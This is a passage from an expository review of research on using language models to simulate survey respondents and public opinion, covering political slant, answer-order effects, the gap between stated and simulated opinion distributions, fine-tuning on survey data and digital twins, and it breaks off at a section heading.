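Santurkar and colleagues compared language models with groups of Americans. Base models came closest to moderates, people on lower incomes, and Protestants and Roman Catholics, while OpenAI's post-trained models came closest to liberals and to well-educated people with high incomes. The slant may have come from the people who rated replies for OpenAI, who were mostly young and college-educated, with almost none over 65. AI21's post-trained model stayed about where the base models were, so post-training doesn't always have this effect. On religion, even the OpenAI models that were liberal overall came closest to conservatives.

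Whether a model seems slanted also depends on which country's public it is compared with. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) put 2,556 questions from Pew's international polls and the World Values Survey to one of Anthropic's chat models. They scored the similarity between its answers and each country's as 1 minus the Jensen–Shannon distance, a symmetric measure of how far apart two distributions are. The model was closest to the United States, Canada, Australia and some countries in Europe and South America. One question asked whether a good democracy or a strong economy matters more. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41% of Americans and 83% of Russians chose it. The model's preference for democracy looks like an exaggerated version of the majority view in the United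 States, but only a small minority in Russia shares it.

Naming a country in the prompt did not reliably produce that country's majority answer. When Durmus and colleagues asked a model how someone from Russia would judge sex between unmarried adults, the probability it gave to "morally unacceptable" rose from 0.8% to 73.9%. That answer is a stereotype of Russian opinion. Only about 31% of Russians give it, while 42% say "morally acceptable", the most common answer, to which the model gave a probability of 0.5%. Durmus and colleagues were also surprised to find that the amount of preference training made no strong difference to whose opinions the model's answers resembled. This makes the training text, which was mostly in English, a more likely source of the Western slant than the raters.

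### Toward the acceptable answer

Social desirability bias is people's tendency to give survey answers that make them look good. In *Mitigating Social Desirability Bias in Random Silicon Sampling*, Chapala, Mironov and Deng (2025) looked for the same bias in simulated respondents. They gave 5,441 personas to each of three models and asked ten questions from the 2020 American National Election Studies, on subjects such as refugees, gay marriage and gun regulation. Llama 3.1 8B often gave a single, socially favourable answer to the sensitive questions. GPT-4.1-mini gave nearly identical answers for all personas on racial diversity and drug addiction, where real respondents were far more divided. On several questions, Llama 3.1 70B chose both the most and the least acceptable answers too often and the middle ones too rarely, a pattern that neither social desirability bias nor a lean toward the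 majority predicts.

Results like these fit a majority lean equally well wherever the acceptable answer is also the popular one. A rewording experiment by Chapala and colleagues is more informative. They removed evaluative words such as "good" and "bad" and asked what "this respondent" would think. Such changes affect how an answer sounds, but not how many people agree with it, so they shouldn't matter much to a model that simply gives the most common answer. Yet the simulated answers moved closer to the real ones on nine of the ten questions for the small Llama and on six for GPT-4.1-mini, although the large Llama improved significantly on only two. For GPT-4.1-mini, the average divergence from the survey fell from 0.103 to 0.079. A preamble promising that nobody would judge the answers, which survey researchers use to reassure people, raised it to 0.148.

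This does not prove social desirability, for two reasons. The third-person wording also changes the task from answering as a person to predicting that person's answer. And a model may give a safe answer because it lacks information about a group's real views, which Chapala and colleagues acknowledge is hard to distinguish from a bias toward approval. On the division of work between husbands and wives, the new wording made the small Llama's answers more varied and less accurate.

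*Social Bias or Social Desirability?* (2026) reports a clearer conflict with human opinion. It uses factorial survey experiments, in which respondents judge short descriptions of people whose traits are varied at random to isolate each trait's effect. Human respondents mostly judged members of marginalised groups more harshly, while instruction-tuned models often favoured them. The paper hypothesises that the models react to particular words in the descriptions, such as "trans", and do not favour these groups in general. Under either explanation, the models lean away from the average human judgment in the same experiment.

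### Slant in current models

Newer measurements often find a liberal slant but don't always compare it with public opinion. In *PoliticsBench* (2026), seven of eight models scored between 19 and 39 on a scale from −100 (most conservative) to +100 (most liberal), and the eighth, Grok, averaged slightly below zero. Zero is only the midpoint of the scale, and the American public might not score zero. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) cites a US study by Röttger and colleagues (2026) in which every model leaned toward the Democrats relative to the Republicans, but neither party is equivalent to the majority.

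Referendums are more useful here, because the result shows what most voters wanted. *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice* (2026) asked models to vote on 48 Swiss referendums. GPT-5.4 agreed with the popular result on all but one of them (97.9%), and Grok agreed on 60.4%. The paper also gave the models Smartvote, a questionnaire that matches Swiss voters with candidates. Most models' Smartvote answers were closest to those of the Social Democrats and the Greens, but on the referendums most models agreed most with two parties nearer the centre, Die Mitte and the FDP. The questionnaire alone would therefore have led someone to expect more left-wing votes than the models cast.

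Scores at both ends of the range are hard to interpret. Referendum results are public, so many of them may have been in a model's training text, which could raise its score. Grok voted yes only three times, and its score implies that between 26 and 32 of the 48 proposals failed. Always voting no would therefore have matched the public 54% to 67% of the time, so Grok's 60.4% is about what we would expect from a fixed habit of voting no. These were also default votes, which are a poor guide to how well a model would simulate the electorate.

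### Errors without a fixed direction

Boelaert and colleagues (2025) concluded that researchers cannot predict which way a simulated poll will err, as they could if models had a consistent slant or leaned toward the majority. The study, as summarised by D'Ecclesiis, Castellacci and Ahmadi (2026) in *Validating LLM-Generated Synthetic Survey Samples*, put opinion-poll questions to language models and compared the answers with human surveys. The models' answers differed systematically from the human ones and varied too little within each topic, but the direction and size of the error changed from topic to topic. Boelaert and colleagues call this combination "machine bias". *Synthetic social data* (2025) notes that it contradicts the "social bias hypothesis" that models mainly reflect the views of dominant groups.

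*From Simulated Citizens to Simulated Deliberation* (Jang, Min and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in six current models. The study asked 640 Korean personas to choose between two positions on each of eight policy questions and compared the results with two national surveys. The table gives the percentage choosing the first position when GPT-6-sol played the personas. A full persona includes a written life story as well as demographic facts.

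| Question | Real survey | Full persona | Demographics only | No persona |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Environmental priority | 68 | 90 | 95 | 100 |
| Environmental means | 54 | 43 | 38 | 18 |
| Climate strategy | 70 | 97 | 89 | 1 |
| Climate technology | 51 | 12 | 76 | 100 |
| Work and family | 61 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Education and care | 58 | 79 | 90 | 100 |
| Economic support | 56 | 11 | 15 | 0 |
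| Housing | 53 | 98 | 97 | 49 |

With full personas, the simulation exaggerated the real majority on five questions and put the minority ahead on the other three. Its results differed from the survey's by an average of 31 percentage points. Always giving the majority's answer would have been off by 41 points, and guessing an even split every time by only 9. The direction of the error could also change with the prompt. On climate technology, 76% of personas took the first position when the model was given only demographic facts, but 12% did when it was also given their life stories.

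A defender of the majority account could fairly point out that the simulation picked the right side on all four questions with a majority of 58% or more, and went wrong only on close ones. Eight questions are too few to dismiss this. But difficulty telling which side was ahead on a close question would not explain such one-sided results. On economic support, the side with a 56% majority got only 11% in the simulation.

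The personas reproduced differences between groups no more reliably. Jang, Min and colleagues made 110 comparisons in which the survey showed one demographic group favouring a position more than another. The personas matched the direction of the difference in 49 and reversed it in 51, with 10 ties. None of the six models got the direction right in more than 51 comparisons.

Other studies have found that models reproduce some of the real differences between groups. D'Ecclesiis and colleagues gave four models the profiles of real respondents to a 2024 Eurobarometer survey on attitudes to artificial intelligence. Several of the simulated samples preserved much of the real ranking of age and education groups on general attitudes, though the models did worse on specific workplace uses such as monitoring staff. *Answering the persona, not the person* cites a comparison covering 67,201 people in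 74 countries, in which language models reproduced most demographic differences in the Global Preference Survey. So the errors are sometimes predictable, and how far a simulation can be trusted seems to depend on the subject.

Low variation, the other half of machine bias, also occurs in conventional statistical models. When D'Ecclesiis and colleagues trained such models on the real Eurobarometer answers, the models made the best individual predictions, but those predictions varied much less than people's answers. This is because, when predictions are scored by squared error on a numerical scale, the best guess for everyone who fits a description is their average, and averages vary less than individual answers. Too little variation shows that a simulator is working from limited information, but not which way it leans.

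### When the order of the answers decides

Suppose a model always picks the answer labelled A. If a prompt about the town square lists "yes" first, all 1,000 simulated residents say yes, which looks like modal collapse. If it lists "no" first, they all say no. The average over both orders is an even split, regardless of opinion in the town.

Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, tested 43 models for this problem. They used 25 questions from the American Community Survey, the US Census Bureau's yearly survey, on matters such as sex, income and health insurance. They read the probability of each answer letter, as Santurkar and colleagues had done, then repeated the questions with the answers in different orders and averaged the results. To see how evenly a model spread its answers, they used normalised entropy:

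H = −Σ p(i) × log p(i) / log k

Here p(i) is the share of answer i and k is the number of answers. H is 1 when all answers have equal shares and 0 when one answer has a 100% share. A 60/40 split gives an H of 0.97, and a 90/10 split gives 0.47.

All the models substantially favoured the answer labelled A, and the smaller models did so most strongly. When Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues averaged over different orders of the answer options, base models split their answers almost evenly on every question, including whether the respondent had given birth in the past year, to which most people answer no. Post-trained models varied more from question to question, but their answers were still usually more evenly spread than the population's. GPT-4's answers were the most lifelike, but they were closer to the census than to an even split on only 6 of the 25 questions.

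A model that answers evenly will seem to represent whichever group is most evenly divided. In our town, 75% of old-town residents and 37.5% of estate residents want to close the square. An even split is 25 percentage points from the old town's answer and 12.5 from the estates', so the model seems to represent the estates even though the question had no effect on its answer. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found the same pattern in the opinion polls that Santurkar and Durmus had used. The groups that base models had seemed to represent best, such as moderates and people on lower incomes, were those whose answers were closest to an even split. The answers of over-65s and widowed people were furthest from one.

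This badly weakens the claim that base models reflect the opinions of particular groups, but it weakens the evidence on chat models less. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues suggest that the shift toward liberal and educated people might also be an artefact, but Santurkar and colleagues had already repeated their analysis with the answers in other orders and reported that the results held. Census questions are also an odd test of a chat model without a persona, because such a model has no sex or income to report.

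More recent results are hard to explain by answer order alone. Jang, Min and colleagues removed the answer labels and randomised the order, so a model that chose mostly by position should have produced results near 50%. Instead, more than 65% of the full personas took the same side on seven of the eight questions. Parikh's models converged on "oak" without a list of answers. When Li and colleagues added religion to their personas, the dominant answer on abortion moved from the last of the four main options to the second, which a fixed preference for one position cannot explain.

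Order effects haven't disappeared, though. On the housing question in the Korean study, GPT-6-sol split 49 to 51 when it had no persona. The researchers had set its randomness to zero, so almost nothing varied between runs except the order of the two positions, and that order probably decided the answer. With personas, the split became 98 to 2. This suggests order matters most when the prompt gives the model little else to go on. Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, likewise found response biases in nine models when they varied the wording and answer options of World Values Survey questions in ten ways.

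### Party groups pulled toward an even split

A digital twin is a simulated respondent built from detailed data about a person. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?* (Morris, Leff and Enns, 2026), the polling company Verasight reports an error in the opposite direction from modal collapse. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has a commercial interest in showing that simulated surveys fail, but it has published its prompts and question wording.

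The company took 1,000 adult citizens from census records and used statistical models, trained on about 15,000 of its own respondents, to assign each person a party, an ideology, a 2024 vote and other traits. GPT-5.4 then estimated how likely each simulated person was to give each answer to 16 questions. The simulated results differed from Verasight's real polls by 6.6 percentage points on average. The error was within about 2 points on approval of Donald Trump and on voting intention for Congress, but 12.8 points on how much people had heard about the US strike on Venezuela. Raising the number of simulated people from 500 to 5,000 reduced the average error only from 6.8 to 6.7 points, so sampling chance wasn't the cause.

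Errors were larger within each party, and simulated Republicans were consistently not conservative enough and simulated Democrats not liberal enough. Morris and colleagues describe this as a pull toward 50/50. That seems inconsistent with their first experiment, in which GPT-4o-mini exaggerated both sides of a question about housing and almost never answered "don't know".

The newer design may have produced a different result partly because the model reported probabilities instead of choosing an answer. If a simulated person is 70% likely to approve, reporting the probability adds 0.7 to the total, whereas a model that has to choose would probably say "approve" every time and add 1.

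The other is how Verasight assigned political traits. It predicted party, ideology and past vote with separate models, so some simulated Democrats may have received a Republican vote. If 95% of real Democrats and 5% of real Republicans hold a view, and a quarter of the simulated Democrats answer like Republicans, support among simulated Democrats falls to 0.75 × 95% + 0.25 × 5% = 72.5%. The opposite error among simulated Republicans would offset this in the national total. Consistent with this explanation, Morris and colleagues found no drift toward the middle among Black voters, young people or graduates, and race, age and education came directly from the census records. Some or all of the drift may therefore have come from how the twins were built rather than from GPT-5.4.

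### Questions that would separate the explanations

Most of these studies can't tell the explanations apart, because on many questions several of them predict the same result. A better test would use questions on which the national majority, the majority of educated liberals and an even split all differ. The town could supply one by offering three options for the square, on the assumption that its liberal graduates prefer the compromise:

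| | Close every day | Close at weekends | Leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real town | 50% | 30% | 20% |
| Liberal graduates in the town | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Simulation with a majority lean (b = 3) | 78% | 17% | 5% |
| Simulation slanted fully toward the graduates | 20% | 60% | 20% |
| Slanted simulation, sharpened with b = 3 | 3% | 93% | 3% |
| Simulation that follows answer position, orders averaged | 33% | 33% | 33% |

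The fifth row is the pattern Santurkar and colleagues found in text-davinci-003, which gave the most common answers of liberals and moderates. A researcher who measured only concentration would count this as a majority lean, and one who measured only political direction would miss how much disagreement the model had removed.

Machine bias has no row because it could put most of the answers in any column. Detecting it takes many questions on unrelated subjects, including some where the liberal position is the popular one and some where it isn't. If neither public opinion nor liberal opinion predicts the simulated answers, but the same errors return when the researcher repeats a question in a new order, that points to machine bias. Errors that average out over repeated runs are noise. Much of the human data already exists in OpinionQA. For training, Liu and colleagues chose questions from it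 on which two groups' most common answers differ, and those questions could also test models already in use.

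## The case that models know the spread of opinion but do not act it out

A model that gives the same answer for a thousand personas may still have learned how divided the real people are. Some researchers argue that simulated polls mostly measure how well models play a role, and that the same models do much better when asked directly what share of the public holds each view. A model "knows" the spread of opinion here only in the sense that the shares it states are close to the real ones. If these researchers are right, part of the lean comes from how pollsters question the model, and pollsters could avoid that part.

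### The same models at two tasks

The most direct evidence comes from Grief-Albert and colleagues, who asked the same models both to answer as individuals (emulation) and to state the share of people who would give each answer (estimation). They tested the base and post-trained versions of three open models: Qwen3 with 14 billion parameters and Olmo 3 with 7 and 32 billion. The 59 questions came from a September 2019 Pew survey on economic inequality. The seven conditions covered the general public, Democrats, Republicans, very liberal people, very conservative people, people with upper incomes and Protestants.

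For emulation, each model answered each question 100 times in its own words without seeing Pew's options, so it could not favour an option because of its position or label. Another language model, acting as a judge, matched each reply to an option or rejected it as unusable. On a sample of 200 replies, the judge agreed with a member of the research team 74% of the time. For estimation, the models saw the options and gave a percentage for each. The table shows the average error over the seven conditions.

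| Model | Estimation, TVD | Estimation, Wasserstein | Emulation, TVD | Emulation, Wasserstein |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B, base | 0.236 | 0.492 | 0.263 | 0.457 |
| Qwen3 14B, post-trained | 0.213 | 0.422 | 0.458 | 0.703 |
| Olmo 3 7B, base | 0.278 | 0.605 | 0.248 | 0.415 |
| Olmo 3 7B, post-trained | 0.285 | 0.603 | 0.372 | 0.573 |
| Olmo 3 32B, base | 0.223 | 0.460 | 0.274 | 0.443 |
| Olmo 3 32B, post-trained | 0.185 | 0.347 | 0.427 | 0.643 |
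| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.142 | 0.267 | – | – |
| Even guess | 0.271 | 0.582 | 0.271 | 0.582 |

The base model was better at emulation than its post-trained partner in every condition and on both measures. The post-trained models repeated themselves heavily, even though the researchers had raised their temperature to 1.5 to encourage variety. The post-trained model was better at estimation in two of the three pairs. The two 7-billion-parameter models were about level, and neither beat an even guess. Claude Opus 4.6, a much stronger model that did only the estimation task, had about half the error of an even guess.

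Base models emulated opinion better than post-trained models did, but still poorly. Their total variation distance was about the same as that of an even guess, which they beat in 11 of 21 cases. Some of this error is chance, since even a perfect simulator would miss by about 0.07 with 100 answers per question. Base models did better on Wasserstein distance, beating the even guess in 20 of 21 cases, because their wrong answers tended to fall next to the right ones. A pollster who needs only the totals would do better with the estimates of the post-trained 32-billion-parameter model than with any of the emulations.

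The test was also harder on post-trained models than an actual simulated poll would be. All 100 "Democrats" came from one persona prompt with a single attribute, whereas a pollster would also vary attributes such as age, sex and education. This would add some variety to the answers, although Li and colleagues found little even across 395 detailed personas. Base models were also prompted to continue an interview, while post-trained models were given an instruction, so post-training may not account for the whole difference.

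Grief-Albert and colleagues point out other limits. They compared answers from 2019 with models trained on text up to 2024 or 2025, so opinion may have changed in between. Economic questions divide Americans by party more than many other questions do. Developers also don't release the base versions of their strongest models, so nobody outside these companies can check whether the same trade-off exists in those models.

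### One character playing another

Grief-Albert and colleagues explain the trade-off with *The Persona Selection Model*, which holds that post-training settles a model on one character, the helpful assistant. On this account, a post-trained model asked to answer as a Democrat gives the assistant's impression of a Democrat, and a hundred attempts produce much the same answer. A base model is not limited to one character, so it can write as the many kinds of people in its training text. The assistant is well suited to estimating the spread of opinion, because that is a factual question, which a helpful assistant answers from what it has learned.

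A simpler explanation is that post-training makes a model's output less random, and characters play no part. Grief-Albert and colleagues say their experiment can't distinguish between the two explanations. To do that, researchers would need to find out at which stage of training the variety disappears, and whether the model uses the same internal representations to simulate every group.

The post-trained emulators made groups differ about twice as much as they really do. This fits the assistant account, since we would expect someone doing impressions to exaggerate differences, but sharpening has the same effect. With b = 3 in the formula for a majority lean, groups that are 60% and 40% in favour become 77% and 23% in favour, so a gap of 20 points grows to 54.

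Sharpening also explains why models can still estimate opinion. Suppose a model always gives its most likely reply. If it is repeatedly asked to speak as one of the residents of our town, it says "yes" every time, and its answers leave out the 400 opponents. It also repeats itself when asked what share of residents would say yes, but its answer, "60%", is correct. Losing randomness doesn't harm the estimate because only the first task needs randomness. Sharpening doesn't explain why post-training made some estimates better, but learning to follow instructions might.

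### Flipping a coin that the model has seen described

In *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) had already separated knowing a distribution from acting it out, using a test that required no knowledge of opinion. They told models how often a biased coin lands heads and asked for a flip. The probability the models assigned to heads was often far from the one in the prompt. The models came much closer when asked to write out 30 flips in a row or to state the probability.

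The researchers then moved on to surveys, using OpinionQA, the international polls that Durmus and colleagues had collected, and a new survey in which 346 people rated how likely they were to read various books. GPT-4 missed the real distributions by a total variation distance of 0.229 when it stated percentages, 0.278 when it wrote out 30 answers in a row, and 0.550 when the researchers read the probability of each answer letter. An even guess missed by 0.363. Meister and colleagues define the knowledge-to-simulation gap as

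gap = (error when writing out answers ÷ error when stating percentages) − 1

The gap was 21% for GPT-4, 9% for GPT-3.5 and 44% for Anthropic's Opus. Thirty answers can't reproduce most distributions exactly, so even a perfect sampler would have had an error of 0.115. That error could account for the smallest gap, but probably not for the gap for Opus, whose error rose from 0.226 to 0.325.

Meister and colleagues conclude that studies based on answer probabilities, including those by Santurkar and Durmus, underestimate what models know about the spread of opinion. This is a good point about what models have learned, but a weaker defence of simulated polls, because a pollster who runs one persona at a time and asks for an answer letter is sampling from those same probabilities.

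### How much the models know

The stated shares are better than the simulated ones, but they may still not be accurate enough to rely on. Meister and colleagues also asked people to guess how groups such as Democrats had answered. On the two datasets they compared, people missed by 0.250 and GPT-4 by 0.204. They don't find this encouraging, because people are known to misjudge the other party's views and nobody would base social science on survey participants' guesses about one another.

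Models did much better in *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025). The study used data from 555 Americans who had rated, from 0 to 9, how appropriate behaviours are in different situations, such as laughing at a job interview. Each of the 555 combinations of behaviour and situation had about 40 ratings. GPT-4.5's estimates of the average rating were off by 0.68 points, a smaller error than any participant's. Gemini 2.5 Pro was more accurate than 99.5% of participants, GPT-5 than 99.1% and Claude Sonnet 4 than 98.0%.

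However, the models had to predict the average rating, while the people gave their own ratings, which Strimling and colleagues treated as predictions of the average. They argue that people who judge what is appropriate are largely reporting a shared norm. But people who know the norm and disagree with it will still score badly. The published standard errors imply that ratings of a typical scenario had a standard deviation of about 2 points, so disagreement alone would put the typical person about 1.6 points from the average. A model that estimates averages moderately well should therefore beat nearly everyone. The stronger evidence is that GPT-4.5's estimates accounted for 89% of the variation in average ratings between scenarios.

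Averages also don't show how widely opinions are spread. A behaviour averages 5 whether everyone rates it 5 or half the public rates it 1 and the other half 9. The models also tended to make the same mistakes, so averaging the estimates of several models would leave much of a shared error in place. People rated reading in church at 6.4, perhaps thinking of hymn books and scripture, but GPT-4.5 estimated 2.7, and Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were also too low.

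### The gap in models from 2026

Newer models have not closed the gap. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models, including Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6. Among other tasks, the models predicted how real people had answered personality questions on a five-point scale. In one version, they saw only the person's demographic details, and in another, they saw the person's answers to the other 49 questions. The models were also asked how the whole population had answered. The table gives Wasserstein distances. Resampling the real people gave 0.26, which is the error that chance alone would produce.

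| Model | Simulated from demographics | Simulated from 49 other answers | Stated, first set of questions | Stated, second set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.73 | 0.34 | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0.88 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.45 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.75 | 0.36 | 0.41 | 0.44 |
| Centaur-70B | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.78 | 0.87 |

Given only demographics, the three general-purpose models were about twice as far from the truth when they simulated people as when they stated the distribution. Given 49 other answers, they were slightly more accurate when simulating people than when stating the distribution. This makes sense if models tend to give each persona's most likely answer, since doing so removes little variety when the description is detailed.

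Centaur-70B, a Llama model trained on the results of psychology experiments, does the opposite. It simulates a varied population when given demographics, but it describes the spread of opinion badly. Over nine tasks, the standard deviation of its simulated answers was 93% of the human figure, compared with 53% to 70% for the best general-purpose models. So a model can produce the spread without being able to state it accurately, and a developer can train for either ability.

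### Asking for percentages

The easiest remedy is to ask the model what share of people would give each answer, instead of having it simulate individual respondents. This restores most of the lost disagreement in the totals and takes one prompt per question. The remaining errors come from gaps in the model's knowledge. Claude Opus 4.6's average error of 0.142 means that one in seven respondents would have to change their answer to match the real distribution. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' results, its error was larger for very conservative people (0.174) than for very liberal ones (0.119), although very conservative people's opinions were closer to an even split and so easier to approximate with a guess.

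Percentages also don't give the pollster individual respondents to study. A model might correctly state that 60% of our town would close the square and 50% would pay for a new bus, but these figures don't show whether the same people want both. The pollster also has no respondents to ask for their reasons.

Meister and colleagues suggest a partial solution, in which the model gives the percentage of people who would choose each answer and a random number generator uses those percentages to pick the answers. If the pollster does this for each persona, simulated people who fit the same description can disagree again. But the generator picks each answer separately, so a simulated resident could support closing the square in one answer and object to the closure in another.

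Researchers can also prompt models for variety directly. Yu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Large Language Models for Simulating User Responses in Surveys*, had models write five claims about the question for each of a person's demographic traits, summarise where the claims conflicted, and then answer as that person. The answers became more varied, but the prompt did not supply information about what those answers should be, and the models still matched individuals only slightly more often than chance. Across three models and three subjects, this method came closest to the real distribution in five cases out of nine and was furthest from it in the other four. On half the questions, the claims all took the same side whatever the person's traits.

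### Using base models

A researcher who needs simulated people, for example to talk to, could use a base model. In Grief-Albert and colleagues' experiment, this restored variety and some of the real pattern of differences between groups, though the differences were about 70% of their true size.

Base models have practical drawbacks. The judge discarded 13% to 21% of their replies as unusable, and if some kinds of answer are more likely to come out garbled, the remaining replies are a biased sample. The base models that researchers can download are also smaller and less well informed than the best chat models. On one of the two measures, the totals were no closer to the truth than an even guess, so a base model is more a starting point for a simulated poll than a finished tool.

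### Training on survey results

Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025), in *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data for Predicting Distributions*, took four base models and trained them further on how 22 groups of Americans had answered 3,229 Pew questions. For each group and question, the training minimised

Σ H(i) × log(H(i) / M(i))

where H is the group's real share for each answer and M is the model's probability. Like the logarithmic score used in pre-training, this does not reward exaggerating the majority.

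On OpinionQA, whose questions came from surveys left out of the training data, training reduced the Wasserstein distance between the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3's answers and those of real respondents from 0.138 to 0.094. Spreading guesses evenly across the answers scored 0.178, and resampling the real respondents scored 0.031. All four models also improved on the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey from a different institution. Training also helped with age groups, which were not in the training data. For these, the smallest Llama closed about 45% of the gap to the resampling score, compared with about 47% for the groups it was trained on.

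Suh and colleagues also tested whether the models were using the group label. People with similar levels of education tend to agree more with each other, but before training, the small Llama's answers for different education levels didn't follow this pattern. After training they did, although the training data included only two of the six levels.

For comparison, they tried a method that combines models trained on text from different communities. It identified a group's most common answer more often than simple prompting did, but its answer distributions were further from the real ones than a guess that gave every answer an equal share.

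Even after training, the best model's error was about three times the resampling score. More training data would reduce the error slowly. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much would bring one model's error down to 0.07.

Researchers agree less about how well the method works across countries. Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations*, trained seven models on the World Values Survey. The training improved their predictions even for countries and questions it left out. But the best model still made systematic errors, and Cao and colleagues advise against using any language model, specialised or not, to simulate survey distributions for now. *The Limits of Simulated Societies* (2026), which also uses the World Values Survey, argues that this kind of training can erase differences between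 cultures.

Training models to match the spread of human responses does less to help them predict individuals. When Huang and colleagues trained two models on about 650,000 examples of human behaviour, the models' scores improved by 46% to 63% for whole distributions but by only 4% to 12% for predicting individuals. *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) found that models trained to match survey distributions did well on new questions in the same field, but on other topics only when those were related. Some also lost abilities unrelated to surveys, such as creative ability.

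### Building twins from personal records

If six demographic facts are too few to simulate a person well, a researcher can supply more. Park, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*, recruited over 1,000 Americans, using quotas to get a varied group, and had an AI interviewer talk with each of them for two hours. A model then answered surveys as that person. The participants took the same surveys twice, two weeks apart, because people don't always repeat their own answers. On the General Social Survey, the simulations matched participants' answers 85% as accurately as the participants matched their own. For example, if participants repeated 80% of their answers, the simulations would match 68%.

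Digital twins of this kind did less well in a larger set of tests. In *A Mega-Study of Digital Twins Reveals Strengths, Weaknesses and Opportunities*, Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) used GPT-4.1 to build each twin from a person's answers to 500 questions, then compared the twins with the people in 19 studies covering 164 outcomes. Many of these studies were new, so their results could not have been in the model's training data.

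Accuracy here is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, as a share of the scale's range. The twins scored 0.748, answers picked at random scored 0.629, and people retaking an earlier survey scored 0.817 against their own first answers. The twins' score is therefore 92% of the human score, but random answers already get 77% of it. Personas with only demographic facts did about as well as the full twins.

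The detailed records did help tell people apart. The correlation between twins and their humans averaged about 0.2, higher than for demographic personas. On one outcome it rose from 0.105 to 0.555, while accuracy barely moved, from 0.892 to 0.907. This can happen when most people give similar answers. A simulator that always answers near the average is then close to most of them, and learning who is slightly above or below the average adds little accuracy.

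Park and colleagues report higher correlations, but they calculated them across questions for each person. If nearly everybody trusts doctors more than politicians, a simulator can score well by predicting that pattern for everyone, even with no information about the individual. Peng and colleagues calculated correlations across people for each question, which removes this advantage.

The twins' answers varied more than those of demographic personas, but less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes. The extra detail did not improve the estimated averages, which were off by 0.35 standard deviations. Peng and colleagues say this is roughly the typical error of a random sample of 10 people, though the usual formula gives a sample closer to eight. The twins were more accurate for people with more education, higher incomes and moderate politics, and they did worst on political questions.

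### Correcting the model with a human sample

A small human survey can correct a simulation whatever the cause of its error. Survey statisticians have long used a similar method, the difference estimator, with other imperfect predictions. Suppose we have digital twins of all 1,000 adults in our town, and 77% of the twins would close the square. We interview 100 of the real adults, chosen at random. Of these, 58 say yes, but 75 of their twins do. The twins are 17 points too favourable in the sample, so we subtract 17 from 77 to get an estimate of 60%.

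On average over many samples, this gives the right total. Whether it beats using the 100 interviews alone depends on how well the twins track individuals. If twins vary as much as people and correlate with them at r = 0.2, the simple correction is worse, with about 1.6 times the variance. Giving the twins the best possible weight avoids this by reducing the variance to 1 − r² times that of the interviews alone. At r = 0.2, 1,000 interviews combined with twins are as precise as about 1,040 interviews alone. At 0.555, the much higher correlation on that one outcome, they are as precise as about 1,450.

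With twins as they are, the method therefore relies mostly on the human sample. It also needs real answers to every question it corrects, so it can't be used for questions nobody has asked yet. For those, a pollster can show the model real results on similar questions. When Meister and colleagues included five such results in the prompt, every model except GPT-3.5 improved, and so did the human guessers. The examples also weakened the stereotypes. Without them, models playing Democrats said they were "very unlikely" to read a given book 13% of the time, compared with 33% for real Democrats, and the examples greatly reduced this difference. This technique, called few-shot prompting, helped much less with the older and mostly small base models that Suh and colleagues tried.

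### Checks that need few human answers

Checking a simulation against a full survey can cost as much as running the survey. *Should You Use LLMs to Simulate Opinions?* (Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour, 2026) proposes two cheaper tests for ruling out a bad simulation early.

The first, logical consistency, is much like the structural consistency that Li and colleagues looked for, but applied to averages:

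town average = w × old town + (1 − w) × estates

In our town, w is 0.6, because 60% of adults live in the old town. The weak version of the test requires only that the simulated average fall between the simulated groups' averages. The strong version requires the same w on every question, because the share of adults living in the old town doesn't change with the subject.

The second test compares the simulated groups with what informed people expect. Men and women should agree that "a circle is round" is a harmless statement but differ somewhat on claims about abortion. Where expectations are less clear, a small survey can supply them.

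Neumann and colleagues applied both tests to nine post-trained models, including GPT-5-mini. The models rated how harmful various claims would be to particular groups, answering as men, as women and as an average person. No model fully passed both tests. On four divisive topics, the average person's rating fell between the men's and women's ratings for at least 80% of the claims in only 12 of 96 combinations of model, topic and prompt. Training GPT-3.5 on human ratings of 40 claims produced the expected differences between men's and women's ratings, but made the average-person ratings less consistent.

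Some of the failures on the weak test may be due to chance. If a model gives men, women and the average person practically the same rating, small random differences will put the average between the other two only about a third of the time. Several of the newer models understated the differences between men and women, so they would tend to fail for this reason even if their answers were logical.

Passing is also weak evidence, because both tests compare group averages, and a simulation can pass them with no disagreement inside any group. In the flattened town, every old-town persona says yes and every estate persona says no, but the average is still 60% and the town passes the consistency test with the correct w.

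A passing result can also stop being valid when the developer updates the model. An earlier version of Neumann, De-Arteaga and Fazelpour (2025) included a third test, which repeats the same prompts after an update. When GPT-3.5 answered as men, its ratings of claims about abortion changed by an average of 1.25 points on a six-point scale between the June and November 2023 versions.

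## How minority and mixed groups are represented

Pollsters usually break their results down by group, and a lean that shifts the national total by a few points can distort a small group's result far more. Suppose 85% of a population belongs to group A, where 60% of people say yes to a question, and the other 15% belongs to group B, where 20% do. The true total is 0.85 × 60% + 0.15 × 20% = 54%, and the groups are 40 percentage points apart. A model that leans toward the majority answer within each group will make both groups look too uniform and, on this question, too far apart.

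### Too uniform and too far apart

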